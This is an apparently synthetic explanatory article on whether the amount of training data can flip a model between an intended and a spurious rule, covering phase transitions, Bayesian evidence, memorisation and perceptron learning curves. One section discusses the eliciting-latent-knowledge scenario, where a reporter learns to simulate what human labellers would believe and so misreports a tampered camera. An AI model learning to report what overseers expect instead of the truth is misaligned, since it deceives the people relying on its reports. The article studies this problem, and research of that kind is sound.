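# Can the amount of training data alone change which rule a model learns?

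## What does it mean for a model to switch from one rule to another?

A machine-learning model trains on examples, which are inputs paired with correct answers. It adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its answers match the correct ones. More than one rule fits any finite set of examples, so a model can answer every example correctly and still learn a rule its designers didn't want. Statistical physicists have found that some simple learning systems change their solution abruptly when the number of examples per parameter passes a critical value. If a model can switch between a wanted and an unwanted rule in the same way, the amount of data alone could determine how it behaves outside its training examples.

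In *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020), Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model, to sort sentences into two classes. "These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase" belonged to class 1, and "These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase" belonged to class 0. (The sentences are odd because a program assembled them from templates.) Two simple rules each classify both sentences correctly. One puts a sentence in class 1 if its main verb ends in "-ing", which excludes the second sentence because its only "-ing" verb is in a subordinate clause. The other puts a sentence in class 1 if it contains the word "the". In the training set, the examples from which the model learns, every sentence had both features or neither.

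A rule here is a function from inputs to answers. The intended rule, in this case the one about the main verb, is the rule the designers want the model to learn. The spurious rule, in this case the one about "the", also fits most or all of the training set but gives wrong answers elsewhere. Nothing in the training set marks which rule is the intended one. Telling them apart takes a disambiguating example, on which the two rules give different answers. For example, if "the vase" in the first sentence is changed to "some vase", the main verb is still "hating" but the sentence no longer contains "the", so the main-verb rule gives 1 and the "the" rule gives 0.

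Generalization error, the usual measure of learning, can miss this difference entirely. It is a model's average error on new examples from the same source as the training set, and *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) defines the learning curve as that error plotted against the number of training examples. If the source never produces a disambiguating sentence, both rules have a generalization error of exactly zero. If one sentence in a thousand is disambiguating, a model that follows the spurious rule perfectly is still right 99.9% of the time. A learning curve can reveal the choice of rule only if the experimenter measures the error on inputs where the rules disagree.

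The rule a model learns must therefore depend on both the examples and the model's inductive bias, which is its tendency to learn some of the functions that fit its data over others. This bias comes from the design of the network, the training procedure and whatever the model learned earlier. RoBERTa's bias eventually shifted towards the intended rules, but only after training on far more text than it needed to recognise the grammatical features themselves.

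### Three things called "more data"

Suppose a training set has 10,000 sentences, ten of them disambiguating. An experimenter who wants "ten times the data" could collect more of the same mix, giving 100,000 sentences with a hundred disambiguating ones, or could keep the total at 10,000 and raise the number of disambiguating sentences to a hundred. Both sets would then have the same number of disambiguating sentences, but the larger one would have about ten times as many sentences on which the spurious rule also works, so the two may not have the same effect. If the original mix has no disambiguating sentences, collecting more of it will never add any.

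"More data" can also mean more pretraining, the training on general text that a language model gets before it is trained on the task. More pretraining leaves the task's 10,000 training sentences unchanged but changes the learner, and with it the inductive bias. Warstadt and colleagues pretrained models on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and separately replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the task's training sentences with disambiguating ones. Replacing sentences kept the size of the training set fixed.

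### Jumps, continuous transitions and crossovers

Ten thousand examples are a lot for a model with a hundred parameters but very few for one with a billion, so physicists work with the sample ratio, α, which is the number of training examples divided by the number of adjustable parameters. Many papers divide by the number of input dimensions, N, instead. The two ratios are equal for a single-layer network, which has one weight per input, but not for larger networks. In *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* (2025), for example, the networks have K hidden units, and the ratio per weight is the ratio per input divided by K.

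They also need a number that shows which solution a model has learned, which they call an order parameter. The standard examples come from teacher-student models, in which one network, the teacher, labels random inputs and a second network, the student, learns from the labels. The order parameter is the overlap R between the two sets of weights, which is 1 when they match and about 0 when they have nothing in common. *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* (Kinzel, 1997) gives the generalization error as arccos(R)/π for the perceptron, a network that outputs the sign of the weighted sum of its inputs. An overlap of 0 gives an error of one half, the same as guessing. In the sentence experiment, a natural order parameter is the score that Warstadt and colleagues gave each model on disambiguating test sentences, which ranges from +1 for consistent use of the intended rule to −1 for consistent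 use of the spurious one.

An order parameter can be used to define "abrupt". In a first-order transition, the order parameter jumps at a critical value. In a continuous transition, it suddenly starts to change at the critical value but does not jump. Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, gives the example of a magnet cooling without an outside field, whose magnetization is strictly zero above the critical temperature and grows steadily from zero below it. A smooth crossover may be steep, but it has no critical value. Fodor (2007), in *QCD Thermodynamics*, notes that water turns to vapour by a first-order transition up to about 650 K and by a crossover at higher temperatures. In the crossover region, the heat capacity peaks at a different point from where the density changes fastest, so the location of the transition depends on what one measures.

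Learners can also change either gradually or suddenly. *Periodic Readout Induces a First-Order Generalization Transition in a Quantum Perceptron* (Benatti, Gharahi and colleagues, 2026) analyses a student that divides the space of inputs into parallel stripes and labels them alternately +1 and −1. (The quantum part plays no role in the effect, and an ordinary computer can simulate it.) As α increases, the overlap with the teacher grows smoothly if the stripes are wide, but jumps if they are narrower than a critical width. In one case with narrow stripes, the jump comes at α ≈ 3.21, where the overlap rises from 0.006 to 0.968 and the error falls from nearly one half to 0.19. Whether a jump occurs therefore depends on the learner and the task, and the learner may not reach the correct rule even after a jump.

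### Why only an infinite system really jumps

Strictly speaking, no real network can switch discontinuously from one rule to another. Kadanoff explains why for physical systems. All their average properties follow from a sum over the possible configurations, with one exponential term for each. In the finite models he considers, the sum has finitely many terms, all positive and varying smoothly with temperature or field, so it has no breaks. Only an infinite sum can have a break, but the change in a finite system can become steeper as the system gets larger.

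The perceptron shows this in numbers. Give αN points random labels and ask for what share of the possible labellings some perceptron gets every point right. Kinzel quotes the exact count, which the mathematician Ludwig Schläfli found in the nineteenth century. It amounts to the chance of throwing fewer than N heads in αN − 1 tosses of a fair coin, and from this the shares follow:

| Inputs N | α = 1.8 | α = 2 | α = 2.2 |
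|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75% | 50% | 27% |
| 200 | 98% | 50% | 3% |
| 2,000 | over 99.99% | 50% | under 0.01% |

With 20 inputs, the share falls too gradually to be called a transition. With 2,000, it falls within a narrow band around α = 2. The width of this band shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, and in the limit of infinite N the share drops from 1 to 0 at a single point. *Finite Size Scaling of Perceptron* treats this as a first-order transition and defines the critical value of a finite perceptron as the point where the share changes fastest. The critical dataset size of a real model, the number of examples at which the preferred solution changes, must be defined in some similar way.

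Even a network with billions of parameters may not be large enough to treat as infinite. If only a small part of the network affects which of two rules it learns, the size that matters could be much smaller than the parameter count.

### How an experiment can tell

A steep change at a single model size is weak evidence of a first-order transition, and the most direct check is to repeat the experiment at several sizes. If the transition is first-order, the change should become steeper as the system grows, when plotted against α. Fodor describes this test for the transition that nuclear matter undergoes at very high temperature. The system's response to a small push peaks around the transition. For a first-order transition, the width of the peak shrinks as one over the volume and its height grows with the volume. Fodor's group found that the peak kept its shape while the volume changed by an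 order of magnitude, and concluded that the transition is a crossover. The same test works on trained models. *Cascade of phase transitions in the training of Energy-based models* (2024) applies it to networks trained on real datasets, including photographs of faces.

An easier way to detect a jump is to train the same model with different random seeds, which set the starting parameters and the order of the examples. Near a jump two solutions coexist, so the runs should fall into two groups with hardly any in between, whereas in a smooth change all the runs should shift together. The average score can't distinguish these cases, since either could produce a mean of 50%. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) reports this split in a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, close to the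 point where it stopped memorising its data.

But finding two groups of runs is weaker evidence than it looks. Nguyen and Reddy attribute their two groups to a race between two circuits in the network, in which tiny differences at the start decide which circuit learns in time. Such a split also doesn't have to mark a critical point. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained 80 runs per setting on a grammar task with an intended and a spurious rule, and varied the share of accompanying sentences that favour the intended one. The runs split when that share was 10%, and still did at 90% and 100%. In a related experiment, *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), some runs oscillated between the rules and never settled.

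Hysteresis, where the critical size depends on whether examples are being added or removed, is harder to explain in other ways. Around a first-order transition, the old solution survives for a while after a better one appears. It is then metastable, meaning that training can remain stuck in it even though it is no longer the best. In the striped model of Benatti and colleagues, the aligned solution becomes the better one at α ≈ 3.2 for the case above, but by their approximate formula the poor solution can persist until α is somewhere near 40. An experimenter could test for hysteresis by adding examples step by step, always continuing from the current parameters, and noting when the rule flips, then removing examples and noting when it flips back. Two different sizes would point to a first-order transition. Retraining from scratch at each size would remove the effect. A learner that is merely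 slow also lags in both directions, though, so the gap would have to persist under much longer training at each step.

### When the metric makes the jump

All of this assumes that the measurement does not create the jump. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) collected tasks on which performance stays near chance as models grow and then rises well above it, and likened the pattern to a phase transition. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the scoring produced this pattern. If a model gets each digit of a sum right with probability p, and a grader gives credit only when all L digits are right, the score is roughly p to the power L. For five digits, as p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, while the average number of wrong digits falls evenly from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. When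 they rescored the GPT-3 models' arithmetic by the number of errors, the sudden improvement became gradual. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities.

Experiments on rule choice can also make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose a model assigns the same probability to the intended answer on every disambiguating sentence, and this probability rises gradually from 0.45 to 0.55 as the training set grows. Its accuracy on those sentences will jump from 0% to 100%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states more generally that a score that rises smoothly with scale produces a jump when researchers report only whether it exceeds a threshold. The score in the sentence experiment is also based on the model's yes-or-no classifications, so researchers would need to check any sudden change against the underlying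 probabilities.

Some abrupt changes survive that check. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports the same tipping point on two multiple-choice exams whether one counts correct answers or uses the model's probabilities. Zhao and colleagues found that their runs still fell into groups under a continuous measure, which also revealed groups that accuracy had hidden. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues tracked the probability of the correct next word through training. It stayed near zero, then rose sharply between two consecutive saved versions of the model, at a moment that varied with the seed. Copying a few internal attention patterns from the later version into the earlier one gave the earlier version most of the ability, so something inside the model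 had changed. By contrast, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a re-analysis of thousands of models on twelve benchmarks that found no classic sharp transitions, although pooling so many different models could easily hide jumps that occur at different sizes. The metric objection explains some reported cases and not others, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also concludes.

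However, most of this evidence concerns model size or progress within a training run, and a change that is sudden along one axis can be gradual along another. For example, a network may acquire an ability suddenly halfway through training, while the rule it has learned by the end shifts gradually across runs with larger and larger training sets. Viering and Loog use "training curve" for progress during a run and "learning curve" for performance against the number of examples, so a critical dataset size would have to show up in a learning curve.

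## When can more data decide between two rules at all?

A critical dataset size can exist only if new examples change how strongly the data support the intended rule relative to the spurious one. The simplest way to calculate this relative support is to imagine an ideal learner that considers only these two rules and updates their probabilities by Bayes' theorem. Gradient training may not behave like this learner, but the calculation shows how much any learner could infer from the examples about which rule is correct.

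Before training, the learner gives the intended rule I and the spurious rule S the probabilities P(I) and P(S), which represent its inductive bias. Each rule also assigns a probability to the answer y that comes with an input x. After n examples, Bayes' theorem gives

log₂ [P(I | data) / P(S | data)] = log₂ [P(I) / P(S)] + Σ log₂ [P(yᵢ | xᵢ, I) / P(yᵢ | xᵢ, S)]

The left-hand side is the log-odds in bits. It is positive when the intended rule is more probable, and each extra bit doubles the odds. The first term on the right is how much one rule is favored before training, and the sum adds up the evidence from each example.

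Suppose there are two possible answers, and the learner expects a share η of the labels to be wrong. Each rule then gives probability 1−η to its own answer and η to the other. Where the rules agree, they give the label the same probability, so the term is zero and the example doesn't change the odds, even if its label is wrong. On disambiguating examples, where the rules disagree, the term is +log₂((1−η)/η) if the label matches the intended rule and −log₂((1−η)/η) if it matches the spurious one.

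### When the rules never disagree

If the training source produces no examples on which the two rules disagree, the log-odds between them stay the same no matter how many examples the model sees. The model therefore keeps favouring whichever rule its inductive bias favoured at the start.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on new examples from the training source. One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic, with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. Infections first grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference. A rate of 0.3 per day with a period of 10 days gives the same early growth as 0.7 per day with a period of 2 days.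 But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic, and about 5% at the peak of the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early data, the forecast depended on the starting value of D, and some predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude. Better counts from the same early weeks would hardly help distinguish the two epidemics, but counts from later weeks would, because the epidemics then diverge.

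The same thing happens in large networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their random seeds. On ordinary test images the copies scored almost the same, averaging 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The researchers also trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. All the versions scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the ordinary test, but they differed widely in how strongly they associated professions with a gender. The correlation between these associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

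D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural failure, in which the spurious feature does improve predictions on the training source. For example, a network that diagnosed skin cancer relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. In a structural failure, identically trained models should share the defect, whereas in an underspecified problem they can differ. A wide spread across seeds is therefore good evidence of underspecification. A narrow spread is weaker evidence against it, because a strong inductive bias could lead every run to the same spurious rule.

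A thought experiment from AI safety has the same structure. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that guards a diamond and contains a predictor, which forecasts what a camera will show. The designers train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room, using labels from people who have watched the video. The intended rule is the "direct translator", which reads the answer from the predictor's model of the room. The spurious rule is the "human simulator", which works out what a person watching the video would believe. If people judge every training scenario correctly, the two rules give identical answers on those scenarios. They give different answers when a thief has tampered with the camera so well that nobody could tell, but people can't label those cases reliably.

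Better-informed labels may not be enough either. Christiano and colleagues consider having whoever planned a trick also label its result, since the planner knows things an observer would miss. These labels would rule out a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates an observer who checks for every trick a human could think of.

The direct translator might still have a head start if training penalises complexity. It only needs to match human concepts to parts of the predictor, whereas the human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason. Christiano and colleagues point out that this advantage could disappear as the predictor grows, because the translation may become more complicated while the complexity of the human simulator depends only on the human. A larger predictor could then reverse the preference without any change in the reporter's training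 data.

### When a few examples disagree

Suppose that a share ε of the examples are disambiguating, and that their labels follow the intended rule except for random errors at rate η. Each disambiguating example then adds an average of (1−2η)·log₂((1−η)/η) bits to the log-odds. If 10% of labels are wrong, each correct label adds 3.17 bits and each wrong one subtracts 3.17, for an average gain of about 2.54 bits.

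If the spurious rule starts 100 bits ahead, the odds in its favour are about 10³⁰ to 1. For a learner that favours rules with short descriptions, that lead corresponds to a difference of only about a dozen characters of computer code. At 2.54 bits per disambiguating example, about 39 such examples cancel the lead. The learner therefore needs about 39,000 examples in all if one in a thousand is disambiguating, or about 3,900 if one in a hundred is.

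For this learner, only the number of disambiguating examples matters, so a hundred of them have the same effect among 100,000 sentences as among 10,000. Experiments that vary the share of disambiguating examples can test whether real networks behave this way.

The crossing point varies around 39,000 from one training set to another, because the number of disambiguating examples and the number of wrong labels both vary by chance. At the crossing, about 40 terms of ±3.17 bits have accumulated, and their sum has a standard deviation of about 20 bits, or 20% of the initial gap. A typical training set therefore crosses between 31,000 and 47,000. For a gap of G bits, the relative spread is the square root of 3.17/(0.8·G), so it shrinks in proportion to 1/√G.

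A sharp switch at a fixed sample ratio follows if the gap is proportional to the size of the model. For example, with one bit of gap for every hundred parameters and ε still at 0.1%:

| Parameters | Initial gap (bits) | Examples at the crossing | Examples per parameter (α) | Typical spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 39,000 | 3.9 | ±20% |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 3.9 million | 3.9 | ±2% |
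| 100 million | 1 million | 390 million | 3.9 | ±0.2% |

The spread shrinks with the square root of the system's size, as the band around α = 2 does for the perceptron. In the limit of an infinitely large model, the probability of the intended rule jumps from 0 to 1 at α ≈ 3.9, which is a first-order transition.

The assumption that the gap grows with the model is weak. A rule about the main verb and a rule about the word "the" don't obviously take longer to state in a bigger network. If the gap stays at 100 bits as the network grows, the critical dataset size stays at 39,000 and the spread at 20%. The switch then never becomes a true jump, and the sample ratio at which it occurs falls towards zero. A growing gap is more plausible for the direct translator, whose description may lengthen with the predictor. The gap can also depend on the amount of data. In singular learning theory, a measure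 of complexity called the learning coefficient sets how fast the gap grows with the data.

### When the model can memorise the exceptions

If the two rules are the only options and the labels are perfectly clean, one disambiguating example should be enough to rule out the spurious rule. That rule gives the observed answer a probability of zero, so its initial advantage doesn't matter. But a flexible network can also follow the spurious rule and memorise the examples that contradict it. It then fits the training set perfectly and still gives the spurious answer on every new disambiguating input.

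Suppose that each memorised exception lowers the prior probability of the solution by c bits, a factor of 2 to the power c. With clean labels, the intended rule overtakes this competitor once c times the number of exceptions exceeds the competitor's head start. If the learner had to list the exceptions, and one example in a thousand were an exception, each would take about 11 bits. A head start of 100 bits would then be gone after about nine exceptions, or 9,000 examples.

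With 10% of labels wrong, the learner can also treat an exception as a labelling error, which takes 3.17 bits. Memorising the exception is only worthwhile if it takes fewer bits than that. If it takes 11 bits, the learner does better to treat the exception as an error, and the intended rule still overtakes at about 39,000 examples. If it takes 1 bit, memorising is better, and the intended rule can also memorise the labels that really are wrong. The average gain per disambiguating example then falls from 2.54 bits to 0.8, and the intended rule overtakes at about 125,000 examples. If memorising takes no bits, the intended rule never overtakes. A network with far more parameters than examples may be close to this last case.

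Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, enlarged networks well beyond the size at which they fit their training set perfectly. When the training data contained a spurious correlation, the larger networks could have a lower average error but a higher error on the minority of examples that break the correlation. In a linear model, the researchers traced this to an inductive bias towards memorising as few examples as possible.

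That bias can favour the spurious rule when the intended feature is noisy. Suppose that in 10,000 examples the spurious feature gives the wrong answer on 100 and the intended feature on 500. A network that relies on the spurious feature then has fewer exceptions to memorise. If we discard all but 100 of the 9,900 examples that fit the spurious feature, it still fails on 100 of the remaining 200, but the intended feature fails on only about ten. Giving more weight to the minority of examples that contradict the spurious feature leaves both counts unchanged. This fits experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, in which discarding majority examples lowered the error on the minority in overparameterized models but upweighting the minority did not. Adding examples that fit the spurious feature can therefore do harm, even if the number that contradict it stays the same.

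A network that has memorised the exceptions in its training data is recognisable because it is much more accurate on them than on new examples of the same kind. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports a large gap between training and test accuracy for minority groups, and only a small one for majority groups. High training accuracy on disambiguating examples is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the intended rule.

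### When the labels favour the spurious rule

If most disambiguating examples are labelled with the spurious rule's answer, the average term in the sum is negative, and adding data with the same mix makes the spurious rule more probable. This can happen even when almost all labels are right. In the diamond example, the human simulator reproduces every mistake the human labellers make, while the direct translator reproduces none. If the labellers judge all the other scenarios correctly, their mistakes are the only disambiguating examples, and all of them favour the human simulator.

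A head start for the intended rule only delays the problem. Suppose the direct translator starts 100 bits ahead and loses 3.17 bits for each mislabeled example. Its lead is gone after 32 such examples, which takes a dataset of about 320,000 if people mislabel one example in 10,000. There is a critical dataset size here too, but the preference changes in the wrong direction, with the learner preferring the intended rule below that size and the spurious rule above it.

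Christiano and colleagues similarly argue that if 10,000 examples are enough to train the direct translator, an error rate well below one in 10,000 is tolerable. They suggest training an AI to point out how a human label might be wrong, and relabelling or discarding the few examples that have an unusually large influence on the reporter. They are fairly optimistic about these methods if the inductive bias already favours the direct translator, but they consider getting that bias right the harder problem.

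*Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) analyses a case in which neither rule is perfect. Each input consists of two signals, and the signals and the label are each +1 or −1. The intended rule copies the first signal, which matches the label with probability (1+γ)/2. The spurious rule copies the second, which matches with probability (1+ρ)/2 in the training data. The training data favour the spurious rule exactly when ρ is greater than γ. Li proves that the threshold is the same for logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, a model that can give weight to both signals at once.

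In Li's simulations, the intended rule is right on 77.5% of training examples (γ = 0.55) and the spurious rule on 90% (ρ = 0.80). The two rules disagree on 28% of the examples, and the spurious rule is right on 72% of those. Li shows that a learner that picks whichever rule makes fewer errors on n training examples will pick the spurious one with probability at least 1 − exp(−n(ρ−γ)²/8). This lower bound is 54% at 100 examples and 99% at 600. More data therefore makes the choice more certain, but which rule the learner picks depends on which signal is stronger.

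If the intended signal always matches the label, the penalised regression still gives the spurious signal some weight, but never as much as the intended one, so the model makes no errors. When a model does switch to the spurious rule, the harm depends on how well the spurious signal correlates with the label where the model is used. The model trained in Li's example is wrong 65% of the time if that correlation drops to −0.30, but only 15% of the time if it is 0.70, compared with 22.5% for the intended rule.

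### When the model can mix the two rules

Li's regression, which weighs one signal against the other, suggests that a model might combine two rules instead of choosing between them. Its reliance on the spurious feature can then change gradually. Ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of the inputs while penalising large weights, is the easiest case to solve.

In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) split each input into a core part, such as a boat, and a spurious part, such as the blue background behind it. The label depends only on the core part, but the two parts are correlated. To measure reliance on the background, Bombari and Mondelli replace the core part with an unrelated one and calculate how strongly the model's output still varies with the original label. With no penalty on large weights and more examples than input dimensions,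 this reliance is zero on average. With a penalty, the model spreads its weight over both parts.

Unlimited data does not always remove this effect. Suppose a ridge regression uses one core number and one spurious number with a correlation of 0.9, and its penalty is 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights. Even with infinitely many examples, the fitted weights are 0.725 on the core number and 0.225 on the spurious one, instead of the correct 1 and 0. Ridge regression in this form adds the penalty to the average error, so the penalty does not weaken as examples accumulate. The ideal learner's head start, by contrast, is a fixed number of bits, which enough evidence can always outweigh.

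Designers who tune the penalty on ordinary test data won't necessarily notice that strengthening it can increase the model's reliance on the spurious part. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, given enough examples per dimension, the penalty that minimises ordinary test error lies in a range where a stronger penalty still increases this reliance. Some reliance on the background helps the model classify test images as long as boats in the test set also tend to have blue backgrounds.

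They also analyse a very wide network whose first layer is random and fixed. It behaves like ridge regression with a penalty added to whatever penalty the designers set, even if they set none. The added penalty is proportional to the number of input dimensions divided by the number of examples, so ten times the data reduces it to a tenth. In this model, more data of the same mix does weaken the spurious feature's influence smoothly, with no critical dataset size.

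In another version of the problem, the training labels follow a different rule from the one that applies later. Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2024), in *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, train ridge regression on data generated by one set of weights and test it on data generated by another. With no data, the model predicts zero for every input. With infinite data, it learns the training weights exactly. Let κ be the length of the test weights relative to the training weights, and θ the angle between them. In units of the squared length of the training weights, the test error is κ² with no data and 1 − 2κ·cos θ + κ² with infinite data, so infinite data gives a lower error than none only if κ·cos θ is greater than 1/2. When the inputs vary equally in all directions and the ridge penalty is the best one for data that follows the training weights, the error rises or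 falls steadily from the first value to the second as data is added. In that case, if κ·cos θ is less than 1/2, any amount of data gives a higher error than none.

Suppose, for example, that some features keep their effect at test time and the rest become useless. More data then lowers the error if more than half of the features keep their effect, and raises it if fewer than half do. If 80% do, the error falls from 0.8 with no data to 0.2 with infinite data. If 30% do, it rises from 0.3 to 0.7. Label noise affects how quickly the error changes, but not whether it rises or falls. Nguyen and colleagues call this boundary at one half a phase transition, by which they mean a critical strength of the shift, not a dataset size at which the error jumps.

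When some features vary more than others, the effect of more data can reverse as the training set grows. The model learns the high-variance features first, because the low-variance ones take more data. If only the low-variance features mislead, the test error can fall at first and then rise as the model starts to use them. If the high-variance features mislead, the error can rise at first, and more data helps only beyond a certain amount. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with small transformers trained to solve regression problems from examples in their input. The results closely matched the theory, and the transformers did worse with more examples when the shift was strong. They saw a similar effect in classifiers trained on up to 60,000 images of handwritten digits or clothing. Those trained on more images were less accurate when the test images kept only a few of the features that had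 predicted the label in training.

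## How can a few more examples remove all error at once?

An ideal learner with only two rules switches sharply at a fixed sample ratio only if the spurious rule's head start grows in proportion to the size of the model. In the teacher-student perceptron, the wrong students have a head start of this size simply because there are so many of them. If each weight can only be +1 or −1, the student's error falls slowly to about 26% as examples accumulate, then drops to zero at a sample ratio of about 1.245.

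The teacher and the student are both perceptrons with N weights. Each input is N independent random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution centered on zero, and the student sees αN inputs with the teacher's labels. Any set of weights that reproduces all of these labels is a solution. If both weight vectors have length √N, the overlap R is the average over i of wᵢw*ᵢ, where wᵢ is the student's i-th weight and w*ᵢ is the teacher's.

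The error follows from the geometry, as Lucibello and Malatesta explain in *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks* (2025). Each network divides the space of inputs in two, with a flat boundary at right angles to its weight vector. If the weight vectors are at an angle θ, so are the boundaries, and the networks disagree on inputs in two wedges of angle θ, which together take up a share θ/π of the space. Since the overlap R equals cos θ, the generalization error is arccos(R)/π. The error is surprisingly large even when the student is close to the teacher, at 25% for an overlap of 0.7 and still 6% for an overlap of 0.98.

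### With continuous weights, the error falls smoothly

Engel and Van den Broeck give an example with real-valued weights in *Statistical Mechanics of Learning*. Their perceptron has 20 inputs, which hold the digits of two ten-digit binary numbers, and has to report which number is larger. One correct solution has the weights 512, 256, 128 and so on down to 1 for the first number, and the same weights with a minus sign for the second. The error, averaged over 1,000 random training sets, starts at 50% and falls steadily. It is small after a few hundred of the roughly one million possible examples.

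The student learns the correct weights for the leading digits first, because most comparisons depend on them. Correct weights for the first three digits of each number are enough to classify 15/16 of all inputs correctly. Examples that depend on the last digits are rare, so the remaining error disappears slowly.

For a large perceptron with continuous weights, the error eventually falls in inverse proportion to the amount of data, but no finite sample ratio α brings it to zero. The university course *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Learning* (Rosenow and Kühn, 2024) gives the error as about 0.625/α for a student chosen at random from all those that fit the examples. That is roughly 3% at α = 20 and 1.5% at α = 40.

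### Counting the students that still fit

Binary weights allow only 2ᴺ possible students, so we can count how many fit the examples. A student with k wrong weights has overlap R = 1 − 2k/N with the teacher. It agrees with the teacher on each new example with probability 1 − arccos(R)/π, and it remains a solution only if it agrees on all of them. The table shows the average number of students left in several groups when N is 100.

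| Wrong weights | Overlap R | Error | Students at the start | Left after 100 examples | Left after 150 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 6.4% | 100 | 0.14 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 14.4% | 75 million | 14 | 0.006 |
| 15 | 0.70 | 25.3% | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 53,000 | 0.02 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 33.3% | 2.4 × 10²³ | 600,000 | 0.0009 |
| 50 | 0 | 50% | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | 0.08 | under 10⁻¹⁶ |

After 100 examples, the students that differ from the teacher in one weight have probably all been ruled out, while hundreds of thousands with 25 wrong weights still fit. Students with one wrong weight make fewer mistakes, but there were only a hundred of them to begin with. A student picked at random from those that fit therefore has an error of about a third. Another 50 examples rule out nearly everything except the teacher.

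For large N, the number of students with overlap R is approximately exp[N·H((1+R)/2)], where H(p) = −p ln p − (1−p) ln(1−p) is the entropy in nats (units of natural logarithm). Multiplying by the probability of surviving αN examples gives the average number left:

exp{N · [H((1+R)/2) + α ln(1 − arccos(R)/π)]}

The first term in the square brackets measures how many solutions the group contains, and the second measures how quickly examples eliminate them. Reversing the sign of the whole bracket gives a simple free energy, a score that combines how badly a group of solutions fits the data with how few solutions it contains. The group with the lowest free energy dominates. The teacher is alone in its group and never wrong, so its free energy is always zero.

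If the bracket is negative, the average number shrinks exponentially as N grows. The bracket is negative at a given overlap R when α exceeds H((1+R)/2) / [−ln(1 − arccos(R)/π)]. This threshold rises from 1 at R = 0 to 1.39 at R = 0.5, peaks at about 1.448 near R = 0.7, then falls to 1.28 at R = 0.9 and 0.68 at R = 0.99. Wrong students therefore disappear at every overlap once α is above about 1.448.

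The last students to be eliminated have an error of about 25%. By this count, students with an error of 10% are all gone by α ≈ 1.09, so none are left for the learner to move to next. The group at R = 0.7 begins with a lead of 0.61 bits per weight over the teacher, and each example takes away 0.42 bits.

The students nearest the teacher are ruled out early because a small change in the weights changes a disproportionate share of the answers. If a small share p of the weights is wrong, the error is about (2/π)√p. With 10,000 weights, one wrong weight is 0.01% of the total but changes 0.64% of the answers. Over 10,000 examples, a student with one wrong weight would make about 64 mistakes on average, and its chance of making none is about 10⁻²⁸. There are only 10,000 such students, so almost certainly none of them gets every example right.

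With continuous weights the geometry is the same, but students can be arbitrarily close to the teacher. The share of students at an angle θ is proportional to (sin θ)ᴺ, so the largest surviving group is at the angle where ln(sin θ) + α ln(1 − θ/π) is greatest. This angle shrinks smoothly towards zero as α grows. This calculation gives an error of 35% at α = 1, 16% at α = 5 and 9% at α = 10. At large α the calculated error approaches 1/α, somewhat more than the exact result of 0.625/α.

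Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, turned the count into a bound on the whole learning curve for any method that finds a student consistent with all the examples. Gardner and Derrida had already obtained the critical value of 1.448 examples per weight in 1989. The more familiar bounds of learning theory treat all students with more than a given error alike instead of counting them group by group. For this perceptron, they guarantee perfect learning only after about N^(3/2) examples, or roughly a million for 10,000 weights, while 14,480 are enough under the group-by-group count.

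### Why the average count sets the threshold too high

The count is the average number of wrong students over all possible training sets, and a few unusual training sets can make that average large. Suppose one training set in a thousand leaves a million wrong students and the others leave none. The average is then a thousand, even though almost every training set leaves only the teacher. Students do tend to survive together, because two students that differ on only a few weights give the same answers to most inputs.

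Repeated multiplication widens the gap between the average and the typical share. Suppose each new example leaves either 30% or 70% of the remaining students, with equal probability. The average share left is 50% per example, or 0.5¹⁰⁰ after 100 examples. But a typical run has about 50 factors of each kind, so the typical share is (0.3 × 0.7)⁵⁰, which is about 6,000 times smaller. Averaging the logarithm of the share gives the typical value, because the logarithm turns the product into a sum and no single run can dominate the average.

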